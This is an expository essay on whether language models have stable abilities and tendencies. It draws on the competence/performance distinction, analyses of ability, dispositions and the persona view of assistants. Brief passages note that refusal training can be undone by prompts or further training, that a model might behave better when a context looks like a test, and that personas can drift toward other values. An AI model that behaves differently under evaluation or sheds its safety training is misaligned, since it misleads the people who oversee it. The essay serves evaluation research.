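# Whether language models have stable competences and dispositions to measure

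## What it would mean for a language model to have a stable ability or tendency

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on large amounts of writing and then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People who evaluate these programs attribute lasting properties to them, such as being good at arithmetic or tending to flatter users. But an evaluator observes only the text that a model produced on one occasion in response to one context. The context is everything the model receives before it produces its next output, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results.

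The difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do or tends to do matters in practice. A company that buys a model for bookkeeping relies on its arithmetic next month, on invoices that nobody has tested it on. Regulators are interested too. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Code of Practice suggests that evaluators consider what systems tend to do as well as what they can do.

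### From a context to an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, the fixed numbers that training leaves behind, turn the tokens of a context into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5, and its probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context, and repeats the calculation for the next token until the answer is complete.

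Small uncertainties therefore build up. If each of twenty tokens in a sentence has a probability of 0.98, the model produces that exact sentence only about two times in three. A token sampled early also affects the ones after it, because it becomes part of the context.

This random draw is the most obvious reason the same weights give different answers to the same question. Some variation remains in practice even at temperature 0, when the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 on one open model. The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Thinking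 Machines attributes the variation mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the software picks. When the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical.

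The remaining source of variation is the context. When someone asks the same question later in a conversation, or through a product with a different system prompt, the model receives different input, so the same weights produce different probabilities.

Let $p(c)$ be the probability that a model's output in context $c$ counts as a given behaviour, such as a correct sum or an insult. The weights and sampling settings fix $p(c)$ for every context, apart from the rounding effects just described. Any ability or tendency a model has must show up as a pattern in $p(c)$ across many contexts, but an evaluator sees only a few sampled outputs from a few of those contexts.

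### Competence and performance

Linguists worked on a similar gap long before language models existed. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. His theory described an ideal speaker unaffected by memory limits, distraction or slips. Performance directly reflects competence only for such a speaker, because real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan. For example, a fluent speaker may stumble over a long sentence when she is tired, even though she still knows the language.

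Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. He notes that a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Machines have constraints too. An image classifier with a fixed list of labels must assign one even to a meaningless pattern of bars, and "crossword puzzle" may be the closest. Firestone reports that people given a similarly restricted choice agreed with the machine's labels more often than chance would predict.

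For language models, the constraint is often the answer format. Suppose a multiple-choice test asks for the letter of the option that names Australia's capital. If the model outputs "Canberra", a grading script that searches for the letter B marks the answer wrong, even though the model named the right city. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), adds the case of a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Such a model may be unable to reply in the form a test requires, yet assign the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

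*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) distinguishes performance from competence and avoids the word "knows", which invites the objection that knowledge belongs to people. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A system can succeed without competence. For example, a program that looks up memorised sums passes a test made of those sums but fails on new ones. A system can also fail despite competence. The paper cites work by Hu and Frank on whether models track grammar, in which asking a model to state which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Stating a verdict was an extra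 demand, unrelated to the skill under test. Too little computation can also cause failure, and the same model may solve a mathematics problem when allowed to generate more intermediate steps.

Whether a model has an ability then depends on which conditions count as ideal, and researchers disagree about real cases. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat average human scores on puzzles that require applying a change in one string of letters to another string. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw scores fall, and concluded that the models lacked general analogical reasoning. Webb's group replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which models did badly without a code interpreter. It is unclear whether counting is part of the skill or an incidental demand of the test. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure arises in the parts of the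 system that explain its successes. This criterion is reasonable, but few evaluators know enough about a model's internals to apply it.

The distinction can also become an excuse, because any failure can be blamed on performance. Researchers can check such a claim by naming the constraint, removing it and testing again. Firestone gives the example of Nim, a chimpanzee whose trainers taught him sign language so that the shape of his vocal tract would no longer matter. Nim still failed to acquire syntax, which made it safer to conclude that he lacked the competence.

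*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, competence is the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text, and performance is what it outputs when prompted. Anyone with access to the probabilities can measure competence in this sense. The proposal suits grammar, where an evaluator can compare two sentences that differ by a single word. It is much less clear which strings to compare for a skill like repairing a large program.

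### Ability and propensity

Besides a model's competence, or what it can do, people often want to know its propensities, or what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. A typical chat assistant could write a cruel reply to a user's poem, since cruelty takes no more linguistic skill than praise, but it almost never does. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour, including biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits.

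One cruel reply proves that a model can be cruel, but it barely measures the model's tendency to be cruel, which depends on how often it gives such replies. More ability never hurts on a task that calls for it, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a model that is too cautious or too reckless earns less on average than one that takes the 50% chance.

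Abilities and propensities also differ in how far Chomsky's distinction applies to them. He allowed that dispositions to respond could serve as evidence about competence, but denied that they were the subject matter of linguistics. An evaluator measuring propensities is studying the dispositions themselves. If a model insults people only when they write in capital letters, the evaluator cannot set those insults aside as interference from the format, because they are part of the tendency being measured.

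A single wrong answer may not show which abilities or tendencies a model has. Suppose an evaluator gives a model an invoice with twelve prices and an incorrect printed total, then asks for the total. The model answers with the printed figure and scores zero. It would get the same score whether it cannot reliably add twelve prices, can add them but tends to repeat whatever figure a document asserts, or correctly answered a question the evaluator did not mean to ask, namely what total the invoice states.

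Further tests can separate these explanations. If the model adds the same prices correctly from a bare list, it probably doesn't lack the arithmetic. If the errors stop when the request is changed to "add up the prices and check the printed total", it is more likely that the model had misread the task, although an explicit instruction might also override a tendency. If the errors continue, the tendency is the better explanation. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a comparable case, in which a system is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. Its allocations are poor even though it can produce optimal ones when those factors are absent.

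### Three senses of "stable"

An ability or tendency can be stable in at least three ways. It is stable across repeated samples if the same context yields the same outcome nearly every time, so that $p(c)$ is close to 0 or 1. It is stable across rewordings if $p(c)$ hardly changes when someone rewords the request. It is stable across situations if $p(c)$ stays similar when the setting changes, for instance from a bare list of prices to an invoice in a long email thread.

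The table gives invented success rates for three imaginary models that add up prices, with 100 samples in each cell.

| Model | Bare list, "Add these" | Bare list, "What do these come to?" | Invoice, "Add these" | Invoice, "What do these come to?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 50% | 52% | 49% | 51% |
| Wording-bound | 99% | 2% | 98% | 3% |
| Situation-bound | 98% | 99% | 3% | 2% |

The erratic model is unstable across samples but stable in the other two senses. Chance can move a rate near 50% by about five points at this sample size, so the differences in its row are not meaningful. The wording-bound model is predictable when a prompt is repeated and does equally well with lists and invoices, but rewording the prompt reverses its results. The situation-bound model is stable under repetition and rewording but fails on invoices.

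All three average 50.5%, so reporting only the average would make them look identical. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues similarly object to single propensity scores because these scores depend on the mix of situations in the test. Success rates also depend on that mix. The situation-bound model would score about 89% if bare lists made up nine tenths of the test, but about 12% if invoices did. Researchers can learn more by splitting the total variation into variance components, the shares that come from the model, the wording, chance and so on.

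Which sense matters depends on the claim. A 50% success rate is useless to a bookkeeper who asks once and cannot check the result, but it is enough for a programmer with an automatic test that recognises a correct attempt, since ten independent tries will include at least one success 99.9% of the time. For a tendency, the claim may be about the rate itself. A model that flattered users in half of its replies, whatever the wording and setting, would have a very stable tendency to flatter, even though nobody could predict whether a given reply would be flattering.

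A claim that a model is stable across situations should also specify which situations it covers. No model behaves the same way in every possible context, if only because it can be instructed to play a character who cannot add. Whether a model that adds correctly only in certain situations "can add" depends partly on how many conditions can be attached to an ability, and philosophical analyses of ability differ on this.

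### Two questions for the evidence

It may not make sense to attribute an ability or a tendency to the model at all. Every value of $p(c)$ is for a particular context, so the property might belong to the model in a kind of context and not to the weights alone. It might also belong to a larger system, because models that carry out tasks run inside a harness, software that builds their prompts, calls tools and keeps records. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a capacity missing from the bare model may appear once the model runs inside a harness. In their example, the cooperative card game Hanabi, adding reasoning and verification steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play.

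The other question is whether such attributions, if they make sense, are true and predictive. Answering it requires evidence from contexts not used to form the estimate. An attribution can predict well without being true. If half of a firm's jobs are invoices and half are bare lists, a score of 50.5% is a very good forecast of the situation-bound model's yearly average, but there is no single job on which that model succeeds about half the time.

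## Conceptual arguments: does an ability belong to the model or to the model in a context?

In a claim like "this model can add", "this model" could refer to several things. The weights are the obvious choice, because they stay the same from user to user. It could also mean the product that combines the weights with a particular system prompt and harness. Some abilities last only as long as a conversation, such as sorting expenses by a firm's account codes after a user pastes them in. And some tendencies, such as patience or bluntness, seem to describe a persona (a character whose traits and manner a model can reproduce in text) better than they describe the weights.

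### Candidates for the bearer

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to abstract models or hardware. He calls these entities quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He uses the prefix to set aside whether the states are real beliefs and desires, as long as attributing them helps interpret what the system does.

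In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report Chalmers's three reasons for denying that the thing a user talks to is the model. A model is an abstract function, which might never run anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, but the thing a user talks to does. And when it runs, its behavior varies so much between contexts that no coherent description fits it. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may process several conversations at once. Even a single conversation can switch between models if the provider's software sends some questions to a standard model and others to a reasoning model. Chalmers therefore chooses the thread, a series of model runs in which each run continues the conversation from the previous one.

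His criteria suit an interlocutor, which should process the inputs and outputs itself, persist through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, actually have those beliefs and desires, and form a single system. Something can be able to add without meeting most of these criteria. Like a model, a blueprint is abstract, but engineers can still use it to work out how much an engine of that design will pull. The weights never change during use, which helps anyone looking for a stable ability. His third reason does apply to tendencies, however. If the same weights produce flattery in one context and bluntness in another, it is unclear which tendency they have.

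Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates for what has the tendency. It might be the stretch of a conversation during which one persona is active, or the set of mechanisms in the model that are at work whenever that persona is active, in any conversation. A tendency could then be stable for the persona even if it is unstable for the weights.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) attribute abilities to the model itself, which they identify with the function defined by its weights and architecture. This function takes a list of tokens and gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. They treat everything else as background conditions: the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens), the temperature and sampling rule, the system prompt, any content filter, and the wording of the request.

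They give two reasons. First, people who say that GPT-4 can pass a bar exam rarely mean GPT-4 on particular chips, so the hardware doesn't count as part of the model. Second, evaluators already vary the other items while assuming that they are studying one model. Some read off token probabilities without sampling any text, and Mirchandani and colleagues raised scores on a set of abstract puzzles by changing how the puzzles were split into tokens. If the tokenizer were part of the model, that result would apply to a different model and not to the original.

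Harding and Sharadin regard the choice of what counts as the model as largely a convention. They say that whatever evaluators hold fixed in every test can count as part of the model, and they accept that a complex enough harness makes a new model. Fine-tuning, further training on a limited set of examples, also makes a new model because it changes the weights. Anyone can restate a claim about a product as a claim about its weights under certain conditions, so the convention has limited importance. Either way, whoever makes the claim has to say what was attached to the weights.

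### From reliable success to an ability

One correct answer is weak evidence that a model has an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could by chance produce any answer that a language model could, but nobody would say it can do arithmetic. An ability therefore requires success across many queries. A query is a single instance of the task, such as the pair 23 and 34, and a prompting strategy turns the query into text, such as "What is 23 + 34?"

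Repeated failure can also be misleading about a model's abilities if the conditions were poor. Worked examples in the prompt, or an instruction to write out intermediate steps, often raise scores without changing the weights. Harding and Sharadin think that most researchers therefore rely on what philosophers call the orthodox analysis. On this analysis, a model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across the task's queries.

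If $p(B,q)$ is the probability of success on query $q$ under background conditions $B$, and the task has $N$ queries, the orthodox analysis looks for the best conditions:

$$\max_B \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} p(B,q)$$

The model has the ability if this number is high enough. On the orthodox analysis, the imaginary model that adds reliably only when told "Add these" has the ability to add, because one wording that works is enough.

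Harding and Sharadin object that a model can succeed by coincidence. Suppose someone enters "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model outputs 57, which is the correct sum, but only because it followed the instruction. Real tests have the same problem. McCoy and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on sentences where those rules gave the wrong answer. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so a high score on that set is poor evidence of causal reasoning.

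Harding and Sharadin answer with a conditional analysis of ability, an idea that goes back to G. E. Moore, who held roughly that a person can do something provided she would do it if she chose to. For language models, they replace choosing with "trying", which implies no will or intention. A model is trying to do a task when aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output. On their account, a model is able to do a task if and only if there are background conditions under which, reliably across queries, its output succeeds if it is trying.

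Their behavioural test for trying is that the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't. The table applies this test to addition. The first two rows give the expected answers, and the random numbers in the last row are invented.

| Instruction before the question | 23 + 34 | 24 + 34 | "the sum of 23 and 34" | Result |
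|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 58 | 57 | Passes both parts |
| Output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | 57 | Fails, because new numbers make no difference |
| Output a random number between 50 and 60 | 57 | 52 | 59 | Fails, because rewording makes a difference |

Taken literally, the test passes models that lack the ability. A model that multiplied whenever someone asked for a sum would pass both parts, because it would output 782 for 23 and 34 and 816 for 24 and 34, and it would still output 782 after a rewording. Harding and Sharadin can exclude this model because they ask which explanation best predicts the outputs, and they tell evaluators to look for inputs on which rival explanations predict different outputs. One such input is 24 + 33, where the sum is still 57 but the product rises to 792. An adding model correctly gives the same answer as for 23 + 34, but the first part of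 the test, taken literally, would count this against it because the numbers have changed. So it is better to treat the two parts as ways of comparing explanations than as a checklist.

The conditional analysis also separates how often a model attempts something from how often its attempts succeed:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Harding and Sharadin use this to explain the effect of training a model to refuse harmful requests. In their view, such training mostly makes attempts rarer without changing how often they succeed. They point out that a little further training, or a suitable prompt, often brings the behaviour back. Suppose a model attempts an insulting poem in 2% of its replies, which is its propensity, and succeeds in 90% of those attempts, which is its ability. It then produces a successful insult in 1.8% of replies. The ability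 is harder to measure than the propensity, because 1,000 replies contain only about 20 attempts, which gives the estimate of 90% a standard error of about seven percentage points. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about abilities when attempts are this rare.

A harder case is a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt leads it to attempt the insult. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it made the attempt, but most people would say that training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the attempt be practically available to the model, and they measure availability by the probability of outputs that would count as an attempt. Since the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, availability is a matter of degree unless the sampling rule excludes some tokens, so someone still has to decide how small a probability is negligible.

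### Which prompts supply the ability

Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to find the best conditions for each model. They would let evaluators use different prompts for each model in a comparison, since a prompt that suits one may hamper the other. This makes it important to know what a prompt is allowed to contain.

Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any function from queries to inputs, so the strategy itself could do the task. A script could add the numbers and send the model "23 + 34 = 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model would only need to copy the answer. If the query changes to 24 and 34, the script writes 58 and the model outputs 58. The output stays the same when the question is reworded, so the model appears to be trying to add. Harding and Sharadin foresee prompts that contain the answer and say that the conditional clause excludes them, but it does so only if the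 evaluator also changes what the script inserts. If the evaluator changes the inserted text to "23 + 34 = 61" and the model outputs 61, the model was copying.

The imaginary situation-bound model, which adds bare lists but fails on invoices, is a less obvious case. A script that pulled the prices out of each invoice and listed them would raise its score on invoices to about 98%. But the model may have failed on invoices because it could not find the prices. In that case, the ability to total invoices belongs to the script and the weights together, since the weights alone can only add lists.

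An evaluator can avoid this by placing the same text before every query, but fixed text can supply an ability too. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a long enough prompt could list all their sums. A model that looked up the answers would get every one right but fail on three-digit numbers. A short explanation of how to carry digits is harder to classify. It works for numbers of any length, and following it takes some skill, but a model that can add only with the explanation gets the method from the prompt. The instruction "Work step by step" contains nothing about addition, so any method the model uses must come from its weights.

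It therefore seems best to treat the difference between revealing an ability and supplying it as one of degree. For fine-tuning, Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computing needed to bring out an ability could indicate how hard it is to elicit. For prompting, the comparable measure would be how much information about the task the prompt contains. An evaluator can roughly gauge this by deleting or falsifying parts of the prompt and by testing queries that the prompt does not cover.

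### When rewording changes the answer

Harding and Sharadin treat wording in two conflicting ways. They count it as a background condition that the evaluator may choose freely, and one good wording is enough. But in their behavioural test, wording is an irrelevant detail, and an output that changes with it does not count as an attempt.

The wording-bound model illustrates the conflict. Suppose that, when told "Add these", it succeeds on 99% of lists it has never seen, a rate that neither luck nor memory can explain. Asked "What do these come to?" about the same lists, it gives different answers. Its correct answers therefore fail the second part of the test, and an evaluator who applied the test strictly would discard them. This would imply that the model was not even attempting to add when it added correctly.

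Harding and Sharadin allow a milder reading. They offer the test as one possible way to apply their analysis, and they limit the changes to inputs that the model could meet in its intended use. If a firm's software always sends "Add these", the other wording never arises, and the model can add for that firm's purposes. A failure after rewording still needs an explanation. The model may have taken "come to" as asking how many items there were, and answered that correctly, or it may need the word "add" to trigger the right procedure. Either way, success with "Add these" is still evidence that the model can add, and the failure shows that this ability is limited to certain ways of asking.

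Failure after rewording is stronger evidence against an ability when memory could explain the original success. If a model correctly answers a published exam question but fails on a paraphrase of it, the model may have memorized the published answer. Because sampling alone can change an answer, evaluators should compare success rates over many samples of each wording rather than single outputs.

### Whether competence can stay hidden

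All of this assumes that a language model can have a competence that it fails to show. The linguist Roni Katzir denied this in 2023, replying to a claim that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. People struggle with sentences such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", but often work them out given more time, so linguists attribute the difficulty to performance rather than competence. Katzir argued that this distinction doesn't apply to language models, because their behaviour directly reflects their competence, and that when a model misreads such a sentence, the error comes from its knowledge. When GPT-3.5 failed on a similar sentence, he told it to think for longer, and its answer did not improve. Katzir (2026), in slides for a talk, still lists competence versus performance as one of two architectural considerations about language models.

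Millière and Rathkopf do not address Katzir, but their work on "auxiliary factors", or incidental causes of failure, amounts to a reply. One of their examples concerns nested sentences like Katzir's. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled such sentences better than models did. Lampinen noticed that only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting. The examples more plausibly clarified the task than supplied the competence, because a few examples are very little from which to learn a rule of grammar.

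A model does only a limited amount of computation for each token, and too little computation can hide competence. Pfau and colleagues trained models to decide whether any three numbers in a set add up to zero. The models did no better than a baseline when they had to answer immediately, but reached perfect accuracy when they could first output a row of dots. The dots contain no information about the problem, so they must have helped by allowing more computation. This is relevant to Katzir's test because GPT-3.5 responded to his request with another short answer, which gave it little opportunity for more computation.

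Millière and Rathkopf's remaining factor is interference between mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network learned a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering with its performance on new sums until further training removed them.

These findings count against Katzir's claim in its general form, since they are cases in which a network contains a working method and still fails. They do not prove that GPT-3.5 had learned the grammar of nested sentences, and the experiments with dots and modular addition used networks trained for a single task. How much the findings show also depends on whether a competence belongs to the weights alone or to the weights together with a limit on answer length. If it belongs to the weights alone, a model with the same competence can succeed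 under one limit and fail under another. If the limit is included, raising it changes the competence, and behaviour reflects competence almost by definition.

### Does a system prompt mask a tendency or change it?

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with dispositions, which are properties defined by what a thing would do in specified circumstances. On a simple analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Mark Johnston (1992) pointed out that a glass packed in protective material is still fragile even though it would not break when struck. The packing masks its fragility. C. B. Martin (1994) imagined a device, the electro-fink, attached to a dead wire. The device makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it, so the wire passes every test for being live although it is dead the rest of the time. In reverse, the device would make a live wire go dead whenever anyone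 tested it. Unlike a mask, which only blocks the effect, a fink changes the object itself.

David Lewis (1997) dealt with finks by asking what would happen if, throughout the test, the object kept the internal property that underlies the disposition. A language model's weights are the natural counterpart of that property, and they don't change during a test.

A content filter is a clear case of masking. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that stops every harmful output before it reaches the user. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability but lacks the ability in that deployment. The filter acts on text the model has already produced, so the model's probabilities are the same with and without it.

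A system prompt is different, because it is part of the context and alters the probabilities. Suppose a model flatters users in 50% of its replies with no system prompt, and in 5% when the system prompt asks for candour. If the tendency belongs to the weights, the prompt has changed only their circumstances. If it belongs to a product made up of the weights and that prompt, a new prompt makes a product with a different tendency. A firm that buys the product needs to know the 5% figure, while a developer who plans to build several products on the same weights needs both.

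Calling the prompt a mask also implies that the model tends to flatter 50% of the time when nothing interferes. Ordinary conditions are fairly clear for a glass, but it is hard to name a neutral context for a language model, since an empty system prompt is also a context, and perhaps not the one its developers trained it for. Removing the prompt doesn't show whether it was a mask, because the weights haven't changed and the old rate of flattery will return either way.

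Testing contexts that the instruction does not cover would be more informative. Suppose the system prompt asks for candour about poems, and the model stops flattering poets but continues to flatter people about their business plans. The results would then fit a general tendency to flatter that the instruction blocks in one area. If flattery fell just as much for business plans, it would be simpler to say that the tendency depends on whether the context asks for candour. Evidence from inside the model could also help if it showed whether the processes that produce flattery still run and something later overrides them.

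No prompt alters the weights, so a model with fixed weights cannot have a finkish disposition during use, though a product can. If a provider's software recognised exam questions and sent them to a stronger model, the product would gain an ability at the moment of testing, like Martin's wire. But if a single model behaves better whenever a context looks like a test, its good and bad behaviour both belong to the same set of probabilities, and an evaluator who samples only such contexts will misjudge it.

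### Dispositions as functions of context

These difficulties suggest that a disposition should include the whole pattern of behaviour across contexts. A model's disposition to flatter would then be the function $p(c)$, which gives the probability of flattery in each context. The 50% and the 5% would be two values of one stable function, and nobody would have to decide which is the true rate.

Personality psychologists responded similarly to evidence that people behave quite differently from one situation to the next. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda (1995) described personality partly through if-then profiles, drawing on observations of children at a summer camp. One child might be more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but not when another child approached in a friendly way. A second child might show the opposite pattern. These profiles tended to recur, even though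 a child's overall level of aggression predicted little about the child's behavior in any particular situation.

William Fleeson (2001) described traits as distributions of states. He asked people to report several times a day, over about two weeks, how they had been behaving. A typical person was quite introverted at some times and quite extraverted at others, but the average and spread of each person's behaviour were stable.

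An if-then profile records which situations produce which behaviour, whereas a distribution records only how often each level of behaviour occurs. The wording-bound and situation-bound models have the same distribution of success rates but different profiles, so a bookkeeper who knew only the distribution could not tell whether to change the request or the document. The psychological studies show that behaviour can vary a great deal between situations and still follow a stable pattern, but they do not show that language models have stable profiles.

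### The triviality objection

Every fixed set of weights defines a function from contexts to probabilities. Even UNIFORM has such a function, and so would a model whose rate of flattery in each context was chosen at random. If having a stable disposition meant only having such a function, every model would have one by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

The best reply is to require that an attribution be much shorter than the full function and that it predict behaviour in contexts nobody has tested. Suppose that an evaluator describes contexts by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the user sounds upset and whether the system prompt asks for candour. The features have 1,024 possible combinations, so a full table of flattery rates would contain 1,024 numbers and, with 100 samples for each, would require 102,400 replies. A simple rule might need only 11 numbers: a starting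 rate and one adjustment for each feature. If the evaluator fits the rule to 100 combinations and it predicts the other 924 well, the attribution is informative. For the model with rates chosen by dice, the first 100 rates would not help predict the other 924, however stable each one was when tested again.

Beckmann and Butlin describe a comparable standard from Goldstein and Lederman, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. The attributions should be accurate, cover much of the system's behaviour, and be simple enough to use. Goldstein and Lederman propose that a model in a given conversation tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursues the goals set in its prompt. Beckmann and Butlin reply that some conversations drift towards a character with other values without any user asking for it, and that a description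 in terms of personas would predict this better. Researchers could test which description better predicts behaviour in new conversations.

This also weakens Chalmers's third reason for rejecting the model as a bearer. Behaviour that varies widely between contexts can still reflect a tendency in the weights if a short rule predicts the variation. For example, the rule "flatters unless asked for candour" describes the same weights in every conversation.

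Such a rule, like any claim of stability across situations, needs to state the range of contexts it covers. Evaluators should base that range on something other than the results, such as the requests a product receives. Otherwise, they could defend any claim by leaving out the contexts where it fails.

On the orthodox analysis, an ability depends on the best background conditions, so allowing more kinds of prompt can reveal an ability but cannot remove one. A propensity, such as the rate at which a model flatters users, can rise or fall as the range of prompts widens. A single better prompt can therefore refute the claim that a model cannot do something, while the claim that it rarely does something needs a representative sample of the contexts in which it will be used.

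## The view that models play characters, and the evidence from training and internals

A claim about a model's tendencies is informative when a short description predicts behaviour in untested contexts. A description of a character might do this. A reader who learns in the first half of a novel that its hero is vain and timid can often guess what he will do in the second half. Several researchers think language models generate text in a way that makes similar guesses possible.

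### From predicting authors to selecting a persona

A base model learns only to predict text, but people wrote most of that text and much of it is about people, so good predictions depend on what those people want and believe. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote part of a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

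The idea is older than this paper. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models can represent the beliefs and goals of whoever is likely to have written a text. In the same year a pseudonymous writer called janus published "Simulators", which separated the network that predicts text from the characters it simulates. The blog post *Janus Simulators* recounts that early writers on AI safety, speculating about the motives of future systems, considered an agent with a built-in goal among other possibilities. A simulator can produce text by characters who have goals without having a goal of its own. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued that role play is a useful way to describe chatbots, because it lets people use ordinary psychological words without supposing that the network itself is like a person.

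Marks and colleagues state their general idea, which they say is not original, as two claims. The first is that during pre-training, the long first stage of training on text prediction, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. The second is that post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose side of the dialogue the model writes when a user sends a message. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, describes users as talking to a character in a story that the AI generates.

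Post-training, on this account, works roughly like updating on evidence. Before it starts, the Assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative as far as the model's predictions are concerned. Each training example then raises the probability of the versions that would have given that reply and lowers the probability of the others:

$$P(k \mid x,y) \propto P(k)\,P(y \mid x,k)$$

Here $k$ is a version of the character, $x$ is the user's message and $y$ is the reply in the training example.

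### What belongs to the character and what belongs to the network

Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs, goals or values to a network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as it is sensible to say that David wants the job. Knowledge and skill are different, because an author's own knowledge and skill limit those of the characters. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the boiling point. In the second case, none of the author's characters will get it right except by luck. When an AI assistant miscounts the letter R in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues think the underlying network probably lacks the right count, so the mistake is little evidence about the Assistant's character.

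The weights would then set the limits of a model's ability, and the character would set its tendencies. But a character can also perform below the network's limit. Marks and colleagues note that base models can write high-quality code but often write worse code, because the best code is not always the most probable continuation. An evaluator should therefore choose the character carefully, along with other background conditions, before concluding that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails at a task when the context suggests a novice programmer but succeeds when it suggests an expert, the weights had the ability. If it fails in every role, a limit of the network is the more likely explanation.

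### A repertoire with a default

Describing a model as an actor or author is compatible with its having a stable character, since fictional characters can be very predictable. Colin Fraser, a data scientist quoted in *Large language models as actors* (2025), wrote that "Claude is not a real guy" and that the user and the network write a fictional conversation together. But he added that Claude has traits, principles and motivations, as other fictional characters do. Predicting the model's behavior then depends on whether the network keeps producing the same character.

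A weighted average makes this clearer. Let $P(k \mid c)$ be the probability that the model writes character $k$ in context $c$, and let $p_k(c)$ be the rate at which that character shows some behaviour there. The model's overall rate is then

$$p(c) = \sum_k P(k \mid c)\,p_k(c)$$

Suppose a polite character insults users in 0.1% of replies and an abrasive one does so in 60%. If the abrasive character has a 1% probability in conversations about code, the model insults users in about 0.7% of its replies there. If that probability rises to 20% in long arguments, the rate becomes about 12%, although neither character has changed. People can therefore use the persona view to defend or deny a stable tendency, depending on whether they think $P(k \mid c)$ stays close to 1 for the Assistant or changes easily.

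Beckmann and Butlin partly take the first side. They call the Assistant a privileged persona rather than one fleeting role among many, because post-training shifts so much weight to it. Marks and colleagues are more cautious and do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent character in every context. Post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and the conversation so far makes some more likely than others. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, discussing the essay *the void*, stresses that people chose this default persona and could have chosen another. A stable Assistant in one model is therefore weak evidence about the next model, even one from the same company.

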